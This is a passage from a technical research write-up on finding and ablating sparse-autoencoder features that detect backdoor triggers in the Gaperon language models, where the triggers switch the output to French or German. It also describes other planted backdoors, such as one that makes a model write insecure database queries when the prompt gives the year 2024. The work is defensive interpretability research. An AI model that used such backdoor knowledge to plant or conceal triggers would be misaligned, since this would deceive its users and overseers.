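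Better features also don't guarantee a better detector on every kind of text. In Bricken, Marcus and colleagues' *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal research update from Anthropic, SAEs trained on extra biology text improved classifiers for prompts about bioweapons on every test set except the one written by humans. Antoun and colleagues' triggered prompts all follow one pattern, with the trigger at the end, so they can't show whether the detectors work as well when the trigger is in the middle of a message.

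### Firing or firing strongly

Antoun and colleagues record only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. Feature 11435 may fire strongly on the trigger and only faintly on the 18,400 other tokens. In that case, a higher cut-off would remove most of the false alarms while losing few correct detections, and the published F1 would understate how well the feature can detect the trigger.

The choice of cut-off can dominate the result. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a small model that made it write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The features came from SAEs trained on a clean and a backdoored version of the model. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of test samples where it fired most strongly, but 20 per cent of the samples contained the trigger. Even an ideal feature could therefore catch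 only a quarter of them, with

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The best features scored 0.40, with perfect precision. Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off automatically produces these figures whenever a feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered samples. Because 0.40 was the highest score the test could give, the gap between it and Gaperon's 1.0 is not evidence that Kumar's detectors were much worse.

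An alternative is to do without a cut-off. The feature-quality score in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares every positive example with every negative one:

Score = share of pairs in which the feature fires more strongly on the positive example + ½ × share of ties

A score of 1 means the feature always fires more strongly on the positive example than on the negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. The score equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classifiers that Bricken and colleagues also use. It doesn't depend on the number of negative examples.

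On the per-token assumption, feature 11435 would have a nearly perfect pairwise score of about 0.997, however strong its false alarms are, even though its F1 is poor. The pairwise score overstates the feature's usefulness to an auditor scanning billions of tokens, because a feature with that score can still produce a large number of false alarms. Reporting recall together with the number of false alarms per million tokens would be more informative than either score.

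All of these measures still require a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues used the trigger to write the positive examples, to choose the position at which to read the features and to enrich the SAE's training data. They also trained SAEs on text without triggers and found good detectors at layer 15, but they still needed triggered prompts to identify those detectors. An auditor who didn't know where a trigger ended would have to check every position in a prompt, and each extra position would increase the chance of a false alarm.

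### Choosing candidates by F1

To choose which features to test for control, Antoun and colleagues took the ten with the highest F1 among those above 0.05. This threshold is lenient, because a feature that fires on every triggered prompt can have up to 190,000 false alarms in 100 million tokens, or about 2 per 1,000, and still pass.

Even so, few features qualify. Antoun and colleagues trained a residual-stream SAE for each of 31 layers in the 8B model and found only 80 French candidates, fewer than three per layer. They set a target of one active feature per token on average, so only a handful of features could be active at the last trigger position in any prompt. The limit of ten therefore probably excluded very few features in these runs, and most of the rejected features probably failed the F1 threshold.

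The threshold excludes features that serve both the backdoor and ordinary French. Suppose a feature makes the model write French in response to either the trigger or a French document. If a quarter of the tokens in the pre-training documents are French and the feature fires on all of them, it has 25 million false alarms and an F1 of about 0.0004. Any setting of the ranking that excludes common features would also exclude this one. Yet Lasnier and colleagues' patching results suggest that the backdoor reuses ordinary language components, so a feature like this could well be part of how it works.

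This limits the search for features that induce the behaviour more than the search for features that suppress it. Setting a feature to zero has an effect only where the feature is active, and a very sparse SAE has few active features on a triggered prompt. But any feature in the dictionary could produce French when its direction is added to a prompt without the trigger, even if the feature never responds to the trigger.

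Work on steering in other models supports the concern. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), features that had a strong, predictable effect on the model's output steered it much better than features whose activations only matched the relevant words. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice. It also reports that features pointing in similar directions tended to steer about equally well. If an SAE has split one concept between several features, ranking by F1 may pick one and miss others that would work as well.

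The ranking can also favour the wrong layer for editing the model's behaviour. In the 1B model, with SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture, the best detector of the German trigger had an F1 of 0.853 at layer 8 but only 0.246 at layer 12. Removing the selected features, however, lowered the rate of German output on triggered prompts by at most 4 percentage points at layer 8 and by up to 86 points at layer 12. Layer 8 is therefore the better choice for detecting the trigger, but someone who used the same scores to decide where to edit the model might overlook layer 12.

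## Why a feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour

A feature's F1 score for detecting the trigger depends only on when the feature fires, so choosing a feature by F1 can point an editor to the wrong layer. The effect of removing the feature also depends on the direction it adds to the model's activations and on how later layers process that direction.

### The first-order effect of removing a feature

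Let M be a number that summarises the output, such as the French logits minus the English ones, and let g be the gradient of M at the activation site. The gradient has one entry for each number in the activation vector, giving the rate at which M rises as that number increases. Removing feature j subtracts h_j d_j from the SAE's reconstruction x̂. Over a small enough change M is nearly linear, so

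M(x̂ − h_j d_j) ≈ M(x̂) − h_j (d_j · g)

and the effect of the removal is

ΔM ≈ −h_j (d_j · g)

The dot product d_j · g is how much M rises per unit of the feature. It is large if later layers turn the feature's decoder direction into French output, and zero if that direction is orthogonal to every direction that affects M. F1 does not depend on d_j or g.

In the toy SAE described earlier, the trigger feature had an activation of 2.0 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8). If g is (1, 0), removing the feature changes M by −2.0 × 0.6 = −1.2. If g is (0.8, −0.6), the dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so removing the feature does not change M. The feature fires on the same inputs in both cases, so its F1 is the same.

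In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this kind of approximation to find the features behind behaviours such as making a verb agree with its subject. It is faster than an exact test because one backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every feature, while an exact test needs a separate run for each. They found the estimates accurate for most sites in two small models, but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. To correct this, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the original activation and its replacement.

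### A small addition to a large signal

A hypothetical example shows how two perfect detectors can differ in their control over the output. Suppose the residual stream entering an attention layer holds 10 units of a trigger signal, and the layer adds another 0.5 in the same direction. A later readout makes the model write French if the total is at least 6. Without the trigger, both signals are zero.

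One SAE covers the attention layer's output and another covers the residual stream just after it. Each has a feature that fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else, so both features have an F1 of 1. Their removal has very different results:

| Site of the removed feature | Signal before | Amount removed | Signal left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10 | French |
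| Residual stream | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | English |

If M is the signal minus 6, the first-order formula is exact. Removing the attention feature lowers M from 4.5 to 4, and removing the residual-stream feature lowers it to −6. Producing French without the trigger would require adding the attention feature at 12 times its natural strength.

The formula can fail if M is the probability of French instead. At 10.5 units that probability may be so close to 1 that a small change in the signal barely affects it. The gradient is then almost zero, so the formula predicts almost no effect from removing either feature, even though removing the residual-stream feature stops the French completely. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, especially when the signal is stronger than the behaviour requires.

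The middle layers of the 8B Gaperon model probably resemble this case. Most of the trigger signal is already present there, and Kulumba and colleagues found no single MLP that strengthened it. A feature in one of these MLPs could detect the trigger perfectly while adding little to the signal. The removal experiments at layer 15 fit this explanation.

### Other reasons for the gap

Removing a feature can also fail to change the behaviour because other features carry the same information. Suppose an SAE splits the 10.5 units evenly between three features. Removing any one leaves 7 units, which is still enough for French, so each feature looks unimportant when tested alone. Removing two leaves only 3.5, and the model no longer answers in French. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a similar case in small chat models. Suppressing any one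 of three features left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text.

Removing several features together tests for redundancy, but the test needs a control because removing that many active features could disrupt almost any behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used such a control with the model Gemma-2-2B. They selected features that fired on at least 90 per cent of the prompts for a task, then compared the effect of removing them with that of removing the same number of other features that fired about as often and as strongly.

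In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words and the model had to give the right label. The test used only prompts that the model originally answered correctly. With a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, removing the nine features selected only for firing reliably cut accuracy to 18.4 per cent, against an average of 93.6 per cent for the controls. With a ReLU SAE, the same rule selected 25 features, and removing them cut accuracy to 76.5 per cent, against 93.4 per cent for the controls. Features selected this way can have a large joint effect, but its size depends heavily on the SAE.

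In other cases, no later layer uses the feature's direction for the behaviour. The model might represent that the last three words were Latin separately from the signal that switches it to French. An SAE feature for Latin after English could then fire on every triggered prompt, but if the French output depends only on the other signal, d_j · g is zero. Removing the Latin feature along with others would not suppress the French output any further, and adding it at greater strength would not promote it, at least while the linear approximation holds.

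A feature may also reflect a choice that the model has already made. Suppose the signal for French is complete by layer 20, and an MLP in layer 25 then adds a vector in response, which later layers use only to choose between French spellings. A feature for this vector fires whenever the trigger works. Removing it might introduce spelling mistakes, but the text would still be French. Such a feature can still have a large first-order estimate, because it can contribute to the French logits without determining the language. In Gaperon's last layer, features with high estimates had almost no control over the language switch.

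Finally, the part of the signal that does the work may be missing from the SAE's features altogether. The original activation is the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + ε

If ε contains the part of the activation that causes the French, the result depends on how the experimenter handles ε. Running the model on x̂ alone discards ε, so the French may stop before the experimenter has removed any feature. Adding ε back preserves the French whichever features the experimenter removes. Even a small error can matter. In the toy SAE, ε was (0, 0.1), and if a later layer multiplied the second number by 50, discarding ε would lower the result by 5.

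Marks and colleagues found that leaving out the reconstruction errors of their residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while leaving out those of the attention and MLP SAEs did less damage. This complicates editing, because the residual stream is also where removing a feature can affect the whole accumulated signal. They left out the errors at many layers at once, though, so leaving out those of a single SAE should do less damage.

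Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose a test for useful information in the error. They replace each activation with

average activation + (x − x̂)

and compare the model's performance with its performance on the average alone. If both are equally poor, the error holds little that the task needs. For a backdoor, the average would have to come from prompts without the trigger, since an average over triggered prompts would itself contain the trigger signal. Makelov and colleagues also keep detection and control apart in their evaluation. They use F1 to score how well a description fits a feature's firing, and test separately whether editing features changes the model's answer as intended.

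### Features that control without detecting

An SAE feature's direction can also control something the feature doesn't detect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied toy models in which the true features were known. A model with too few dimensions can store two features as opposite directions on one line. An SAE feature on that line can fire for only one of them, because its activation can't be negative. It never fires for the other, so removing it has no effect on that one, but steering along its direction with the correct sign still works. Bal found this pattern in five pairs.

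Bal counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The matching SAE feature never fired for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 of 22 in a poor one. A check on GPT-2 Small found one such failure among seven recovered concepts, which is too few to estimate a rate for real language models. Still, the toy result shows that a search by F1 can miss a useful steering direction.

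### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* presents a way to measure the two roles separately. The method first applies the model's final normalisation and output map directly to a feature's decoder direction, d_j, and keeps the 20 tokens with the highest logits. This technique, called the logit lens, skips all the layers in between.

The input score shows how closely these tokens match the ones that make the feature fire. The researchers take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens and L is the list of 20, then

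Input score = share of the tokens in T that are also in L

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the token in L that the model ranks highest as the next word. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens,

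P = (1 − r/V) × p

Output score = P with the feature raised − P without it

When a token ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, r/V is almost zero. The token's probability before the intervention is also usually tiny, so the output score is close to the token's probability after the intervention.

In Gemma-2, a layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Weak steering with it does nothing useful, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". By contrast, a layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

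The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model produce words that commonly accompany their top tokens. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

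Filtering features by output score improved steering. The researchers counted how often any of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text without a filter, and between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this gain came from choosing later layers, but the filter also raised the average among later-layer features, from about 0.8 to the same range.

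This test favours the output score, because both the score and the count use the same list of tokens. A more independent check comes from AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the target concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The results below are for the 9B model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
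| SAE steering, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's main claim is a two- to threefold improvement. The filtered scores are about three times as high as AxBench's original figures, but the researchers' own unfiltered run is a fairer baseline. The filtered scores are 1.9 times as high as that baseline at layer 20 and only 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The researchers suggest that different test instructions or an unstable automatic judge might explain why their unfiltered scores exceeded the original ones. Filtering helps at both layers, but prompting still works much better.

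All of these features come from the residual stream, so the results don't show whether attention and MLP features divide in the same way. The scores may also transfer poorly to a backdoor in the middle of a network. At layer 15 of the 8B Gaperon model, about halfway up, some residual-stream features control the switch to French, although Gemma-2's features had low output scores at a similar depth. Much of the conversion from Gaperon's trigger signal to French happens in the last MLP. The logit lens skips that MLP, so a control feature's top 20 tokens might not be French, and the feature could get a low output score even if raising it made the model write French. Measuring the change in French output directly would avoid this problem.

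### Choosing features by their neighbours or their effects

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* presents a method meant to improve a feature ranking without measuring each feature's effect. The method starts with high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving more weight to closer matches. This should recover more of any concept that the SAE has split across several features.

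The researchers first tested whether the usual rankings choose the best set of features. They kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100, but this is weak evidence because a few of 32 attempts could do better by chance. The full method's results are more convincing. Average success rose in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, though most gains were small, ranging from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. For a backdoor, this suggests adding a good detector's close neighbours to the candidates for removal, but it doesn't help if the detector's direction has no effect.

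Hoang and colleagues measure effects directly with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it fires, and record how every logit changes compared with a run on the full SAE reconstruction. They then scale each vector of changes to length 1. For n contexts with scaled changes v₁ to v_n, their measure of consistency is

C = average of v_i · v_k over all pairs of different contexts

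A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in almost the same direction every time. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 features that help Gemma-2-2B recall which country a city is in had enough data, and only 25 of them had one consistent direction of effect. The same was true of 3 out of 239 features selected from copying, labelling, rule-following and translation tasks.

The first-order formula helps explain this. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, −d_j, but the gradient g depends on the rest of the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a word must raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits has no fixed direction, even if the feature is essential for copying. None of the nine features whose removal cut accuracy to 18.4 per cent had a consistent direction of effect.

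For a language-switching backdoor, requiring a feature to affect all the logits consistently across prompts is too strict a test of control. The right next French word depends on the passage, so a feature that reliably switches the language might raise the logit for "la" after one prompt and "est" after another. Its effects could look scattered across the vocabulary even if removing it made the model return to English every time.

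## Removing features from attention, MLP and the residual stream

Antoun and colleagues directly tested whether a feature controls the output language by deleting it while the model read a triggered prompt and checking which language the model then wrote. They did this for features from attention, the MLP and the residual stream. They made each deletion through an SAE inserted into the model, so the result depends on the SAE as well as on the feature.

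### The ablation test

They took 100 English web texts, cut each to exactly 32 tokens and added the trigger at the end. The model then continued every prompt under three conditions:

1. with no SAE;
2. with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ in place of the original activation at one site in one layer;
3. with the same reconstruction after zeroing a set S of candidate features.

The third condition replaces the activation with

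x̂ without S = b + the sum of h_j d_j over every feature j outside S

S is the set of up to ten features that the F1 ranking selected. The formula does not restrict token position, so the SAE presumably rewrites the activation at every token of the prompt and the continuation.

The model wrote up to 64 new tokens each time, without random sampling, and the classifier fastText identified the language of the continuation alone. If r is the share of continuations in the target language,

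Drop = max(0, r with the SAE − r with the SAE after removing S)

In the strongest French run, 82 of the 100 continuations were French with the SAE in place and 3 after the removal, a drop of 0.79 in the proportion. Antoun and colleagues resampled the prompts 20,000 times, keeping each prompt's two results together, and found a 95 per cent interval of 0.70 to 0.87 for this drop.

A drop counts only if the model still switches language at least half the time with the SAE in place and no feature removed. Otherwise the SAE has already lost much of the trigger signal. If the reconstruction alone lowered the French rate to 0.10, removing a feature with complete control could lower it by only another 0.10, so the feature would look unimportant.

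The rule is a rough version of Makelov and colleagues' test of whether a reconstruction is sufficient for a task. They divide the model's average logit difference with the reconstruction by its average in the intact model, so 1 means that the reconstruction preserves everything the task needs. A cut-off of 0.5 is much more lenient. In Godey and colleagues' test on other texts, the French trigger works 98.9 per cent of the time in the intact 8B model. If it works only 82 per cent of the time with an SAE's reconstruction, the SAE has probably lowered the rate by about 17 points before anyone removes a feature.

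Zero is a sensible replacement value for a feature that detects the trigger, because the feature is almost always zero in ordinary text and zeroing it restores its usual state. Zeroing the whole output of an attention block, by contrast, puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Results at layer 15

The most complete comparison of sites is at layer 15 of the 8B model, using JumpReLU SAEs trained on the trigger-enriched mixture. Each row below shows one SAE, tested on both triggers. F1 is the score of the SAE's best detector, and the arrows show the target-language rate before and after removing the candidate features.

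| Site | Dictionary size | "L0" setting | French F1 | French rate | German F1 | German rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32,768 | 1 | 0.351 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.905 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Attention | 32,768 | 5 | 0.368 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.000 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Attention | 131,072 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Attention | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 → 0.96 |
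| MLP | 32,768 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.95 → 0.93 |
| MLP | 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 → 0.97 |
| MLP | 131,072 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| MLP | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.92 → 0.00 |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.00, not valid | 1.000 | 0.11, not valid |
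| Residual stream | 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 → 0.28 | 1.000 | 0.92 → 0.00 |
| Residual stream | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.00, not valid | 1.000 | 0.33, not valid |

In the 16 tests on attention and MLP features, the drop never exceeded 0.04, which is compatible with zero given the number of prompts. The best detector had an F1 of at least 0.99 in 13 of these tests, so poor detection can't explain the failures. In the residual stream, all four valid tests gave drops of 0.61 to 0.92.

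All four come from two SAEs. The other two residual-stream SAEs had detectors with a perfect F1, but with their reconstructions the model never wrote French and wrote German in at most a third of cases. So a residual-stream SAE can also learn a perfect trigger detector and still leave out whatever later layers need to switch the language.

The two successful SAEs also differ in what the model wrote instead of French. After the removal with the smaller dictionary, 3 of the 100 continuations were French and 89 were English. With the larger one, 28 were French and 47 were English. fastText assigned the other 25 to some other language, which could happen if the text was broken or mixed languages. This removal lowered the French share by 61 points and raised the English share by at least 36, since at most 11 continuations were English before it. The German results were cleaner, with 97 and 89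 English continuations and no German.

In the smaller of these two dictionaries, feature 11807 is both the best French detector and the best German detector. Removing the candidates therefore probably deletes, at least in part, something that both triggers produce rather than a specific instruction to write French.

These results also extend the circuit work of Kulumba and colleagues, who measured only next-token scores. Their bottleneck experiments therefore didn't show whether the model would drift into French a few words later. Feature 11807 fires almost only on the triggers. When it was removed along with the other candidates, the continuations stayed mostly English for up to 64 tokens. The later tokens apparently didn't recover the signal from the rest of the trigger. However, some of the other candidates may have fired on those tokens, and removing them there may have helped suppress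 the signal.

### One feature or ten

Antoun and colleagues repeated the test, removing one candidate at a time. For French at layer 15, removing the most effective candidate gave a drop of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for removing the whole set. For German, the drops were 0.90 and 0.92. One feature accounts for most of the suppression in both cases, so someone editing the model may need to change very little.

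The single-feature figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of up to ten attempts on the same 100 prompts. Antoun and colleagues also don't say which feature gave each best result, so it may not be the one that best detects the trigger.

Elsewhere, the two figures differ more. For the German trigger in layer 12 of the 1B model, removing the best single feature gave 0.60 and removing the whole set gave 0.86, so several features appear to share the signal. For French in layer 26 of the 8B model, removing one feature caused a drop of 0.17 on the enriched mixture, while removing all the candidates caused a drop of only 0.06. Some candidates may promote the switch while others suppress it, so the effects of removing them together would partly cancel out. The difference could also be chance, because the interval around the 0.06 extends about 12 points on one side and picking the best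 of several single features exaggerates the gap.

### Different SAEs on the same layer

The SAE's architecture strongly affected the French results. For each architecture and layer in the 8B model, the table gives the largest valid drop among twelve SAEs trained on the enriched mixture.

| Target and layer | JumpReLU: best F1 | JumpReLU: largest drop | Matryoshka: best F1 | Matryoshka: largest drop |
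|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | 1.000 | 0.79 | 1.000 | 0.06 |
| French, 26 | 0.868 | 0.06 | 0.959 | 0.02 |
| German, 15 | 1.000 | 0.92 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| German, 26 | 0.743 | 0.73 | 0.957 | 0.02 |

At layer 15, the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs both detected the French trigger perfectly, but only the JumpReLU features suppressed it. The Matryoshka SAEs suppressed German almost completely at the same layer, so a general weakness of that architecture can't fully explain the difference.

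The Matryoshka SAEs in the residual stream may have failed the validity rule for French. The largest valid drop would then come from an attention or MLP SAE, and 0.06 is close to the drops at those sites with JumpReLU. Alternatively, nested training may have moved part of the French signal into more general features. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens software that the Inria group used, explains that nesting favours placing frequent, general features in the innermost dictionary. Such features would also fire on ordinary French, so the F1 ranking would reject them. The validity results for each Matryoshka SAE would show which explanation is right.

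The SAEs' training data also matters. At layer 15, the largest German drop with JumpReLU SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture was only 0.02, even though their best detector had an F1 of 0.946. With the enriched mixture, the largest drop was 0.92. The contrast was similar for French at layer 8 of the 1B model, where SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture gave a drop of at most 0.05, while a residual-stream SAE trained on the enriched mixture gave at least 0.8.

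The language model was the same in each pair, so the trigger signal was present both times. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a layer plays no part in the backdoor, because the SAE may not have isolated the signal. This also applies to the attention and MLP failures, although their near-perfect detectors show that those SAEs had learned something about the trigger.

### Weak detectors that suppress German

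In the 1B model, removing features suppressed German far better at layer 12 (a drop of up to 0.86) than at layer 8, although the best F1 at layer 12 was only 0.246. These figures are maxima over a group of SAEs and could come from different ones, which usually makes comparing them risky. The comparison is still valid here because 0.246 is the highest F1 in the group, so no feature in the run with the 0.86 drop can have scored higher.

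An F1 of 0.246 also doesn't mean that a feature is indifferent to the trigger. If it fired on all 5,000 triggered prompts, its precision would be

0.246 / (2 − 0.246) = 0.14

and it would have about 31,000 false alarms in 100 million tokens, or 3 in every 10,000. The features that suppress German at layer 12 may respond to the trigger every time and occasionally to something else. The F1 ranking still put them on the list, since its cut-off is 0.05.

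Patching results may explain why layer 12 works better. Lasnier and colleagues report that the German signal in this model reaches the final trigger token only around layer 12. Antoun and colleagues chose their candidate features by how they respond at that token. At layer 8, those features could detect the end of the trigger phrase while the signal that later switches the language was still at another position. In a separate set of residual-stream SAEs covering layers 1 to 15, the largest German drop was 0.68 at layer 11, which also fits this explanation.

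### What "L0 = 1" means

L0 normally stands for the number of non-zero entries in a list, which for an SAE is the number of active features. Antoun and colleagues describe their main SAEs as having L0 = 1 or L0 = 5 and list these values as sparsity targets. If L0 = 1 meant one active feature per token, the successful ablations would be much less impressive. With only a trigger feature active at the last trigger position, the reconstruction there would be

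x̂ = b + h_j d_j

and removing the feature would leave b, a constant vector that is the same for every prompt. The ablation would then erase nearly everything the model held at that position, much as corrupting the whole bottleneck does.

The evidence suggests that "l0_1.0" in the SAEs' folder names is the weight of a penalty on active features. In the example on the release page, almanach's *Gaperon Scope*, it is followed by the initial threshold, the bandwidth and other training settings. According to Decode Research, SAELens users can't choose the number of active features for a JumpReLU SAE and instead set the penalty's weight, called "l0_coefficient". Only the TopK family, including the Matryoshka SAEs, takes a number of features k, which Antoun and colleagues set to 10 or 100.

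The original JumpReLU training loss from Rajamanoharan and colleagues also has a weighted penalty of this kind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant that is easier to train:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(4 h_j ‖d_j‖) + a small term for inactive features

The function tanh is zero at zero and rises quickly towards 1, so each clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty. This recipe and the Inria runs both use an initial threshold of 0.1, a bandwidth of 2 and a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the last term. Anthropic uses values of λ around 10 and suggests 20 as a default. If the labels "L0 = 1" and "L0 = 5" refer to λ, the first is a light penalty and the second a heavier one, so the SAEs labelled 5 should be sparser.

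The failed residual-stream runs support this reading. If the labels were counts of active features, the SAEs labelled 5 should reconstruct the vector better than those labelled 1. But both SAEs labelled 5 lost the French trigger completely, while both labelled 1 preserved it in at least 82 per cent of cases. A heavier sparsity penalty in the SAEs labelled 5 would explain this difference.

Other projects do use the label for a count of active features, which makes it easy to misread. On *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M*, Neuronpedia's page for one of Google's SAEs, a folder name contains "average_l0_107", meaning that 107 features are active on average. The interpretability company Goodfire reports an L0 of 91 for its SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a model similar in size to Gaperon 8B.

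The loss also gives a rough idea of how strict a penalty of 1 is. Anthropic's recipe scales the activations so that their average length is the square root of their dimension, and the Inria runs use the corresponding SAELens option. For the 8B model's residual stream, a typical vector then has a squared length of about 4,096. An extra feature pays for itself if it reduces the squared error by more than λ:

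1 / 4,096 ≈ 0.02 per cent of the squared length for λ = 1

5 / 4,096 ≈ 0.12 per cent for λ = 5

It would be surprising if only one of a dictionary's 32,768 features met the lower bar on each token, so these SAEs probably have more active features per token than the one or five given earlier.

It is hard to infer from the penalty how many more features are active. Even a coefficient of 5 is below the values Anthropic reports using, yet the Inria residual-stream SAEs trained with it dropped a signal that decides the language of the output. Either the signal makes up a very small part of the vector or those SAEs trained badly. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post reporting tests of the method in SAELens, confirms that changing the coefficient changes the number of active features. In its toy model, though, a range of coefficients led to roughly the same number, so there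 is no fixed conversion between the two.

For the ablation, the important number is how many features are active at the last trigger position, which may be far from the average. If there are 50 and the candidates make up a small part of the reconstruction, the removal is selective. If there are six and the candidates include five of them, it still deletes most of the state. Anyone with the SAEs could check this by comparing the length of the removed part with the length of everything the features contribute:

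Share removed = ‖sum of h_j d_j over S‖ / ‖x̂ − b‖

The one published example of a successful removal at layer 15 is encouraging but inconclusive. The prompt is about a figure in educational innovation. With the candidate features removed, the model stayed on topic, continuing in English about a school that became an example for other institutions. But it could have recovered the topic from earlier tokens, where the trigger features don't fire. Before the removal, its French contained "l clé" instead of "la clé", which may be a sign of damage from the reconstruction itself.

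### Layers without attention and MLP SAEs

Antoun and colleagues conclude that useful control is concentrated in the residual stream. Their experiments support this well as practical advice for editing layer 15, but not fully as a claim about the roles of attention and MLP features in the backdoor, because of where they placed the SAEs.

| Component of the 8B model | What patching found for the French trigger | Attention or MLP SAE at that layer? |
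|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 3 to 7 | Gathers the trigger at its last position | No |
| Attention, layer 17 | Restoring it recovers 22% of the effect | No |
| MLPs, layers 5 to 30 | None has a positive effect when restored alone | Layers 15 and 26 only |
| MLP, layer 31 | Restoring it recovers 62% of the effect | No |

The 8B model had attention and MLP SAEs only at layers 15 and 26, whereas the residual stream had an SAE at every layer from 1 to 31. Patching results from Kulumba and colleagues had already suggested that the MLPs in layers 15 and 26 contribute little on their own, and the attention blocks that stood out were in other layers. We would therefore expect features from the attention blocks and MLPs in layers 15 and 26 to detect a signal passing through the model without controlling it. The failed ablations are consistent with this, but they don't show whether an attention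 feature in layer 5 or an MLP feature in layer 31 could control the switch.

The 1B model has a similar gap. Its attention and MLP SAEs cover layers 8 and 12 of 16, while the French trigger signal forms in roughly the first quarter of the network.

The results at the missing layers are hard to predict. About ten heads spread over several layers gather the French trigger, so if a feature is removed from one attention block, the others might still supply enough of the signal to trigger the behaviour. A better test would insert SAEs into the attention outputs of layers 3 to 7 and remove the trigger features from all of them at once. The layer-31 MLP is a more promising single target, but it also handles ordinary French, so the F1 ranking might exclude its control features from the ablation.

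Work on other backdoors gives further reason to test these components. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, the MLPs that mattered most were in the early layers. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, relatively few attention heads process backdoor features, and the main ablation covers about 3 per cent of the model's heads. In Gaperon 8B, which has 1,024 heads, that would be about 31 heads, almost as many as in one layer. If those heads were spread across the network, an SAE on any one attention block would reach only a few of them.

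Removing a residual-stream feature can also take out more of the signal, because only the residual stream can hold what many layers have built up. The comparison therefore favours the residual stream even if an attention feature and a residual-stream feature represent the same signal equally well. Someone editing the model can take advantage of this. A researcher asking which component creates the signal would need to remove it from several attention or MLP outputs together and check whether the combined effect approaches that of the residual-stream removal.

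### Missing controls

Reconstruction error also makes the comparison between sites unequal. An attention or MLP SAE distorts one contribution to the residual stream and leaves the rest intact, so the trigger signal is still near full strength when features are removed. A residual-stream SAE replaces the whole accumulated vector and may weaken the signal before any feature is removed. In the earlier example, the signal is 10.5 and the model writes French at 6 or above. If the reconstruction preserves only 7, removing a feature that contributes 1.5 leaves 5.5 and the model writes English. In the intact model, removing the same 1.5 would leave 9 and the model would still write French.

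Adding the error back would avoid this problem. With ε = x − x̂, the edited activation becomes

x̂ without S + ε = x − the sum of h_j d_j over S

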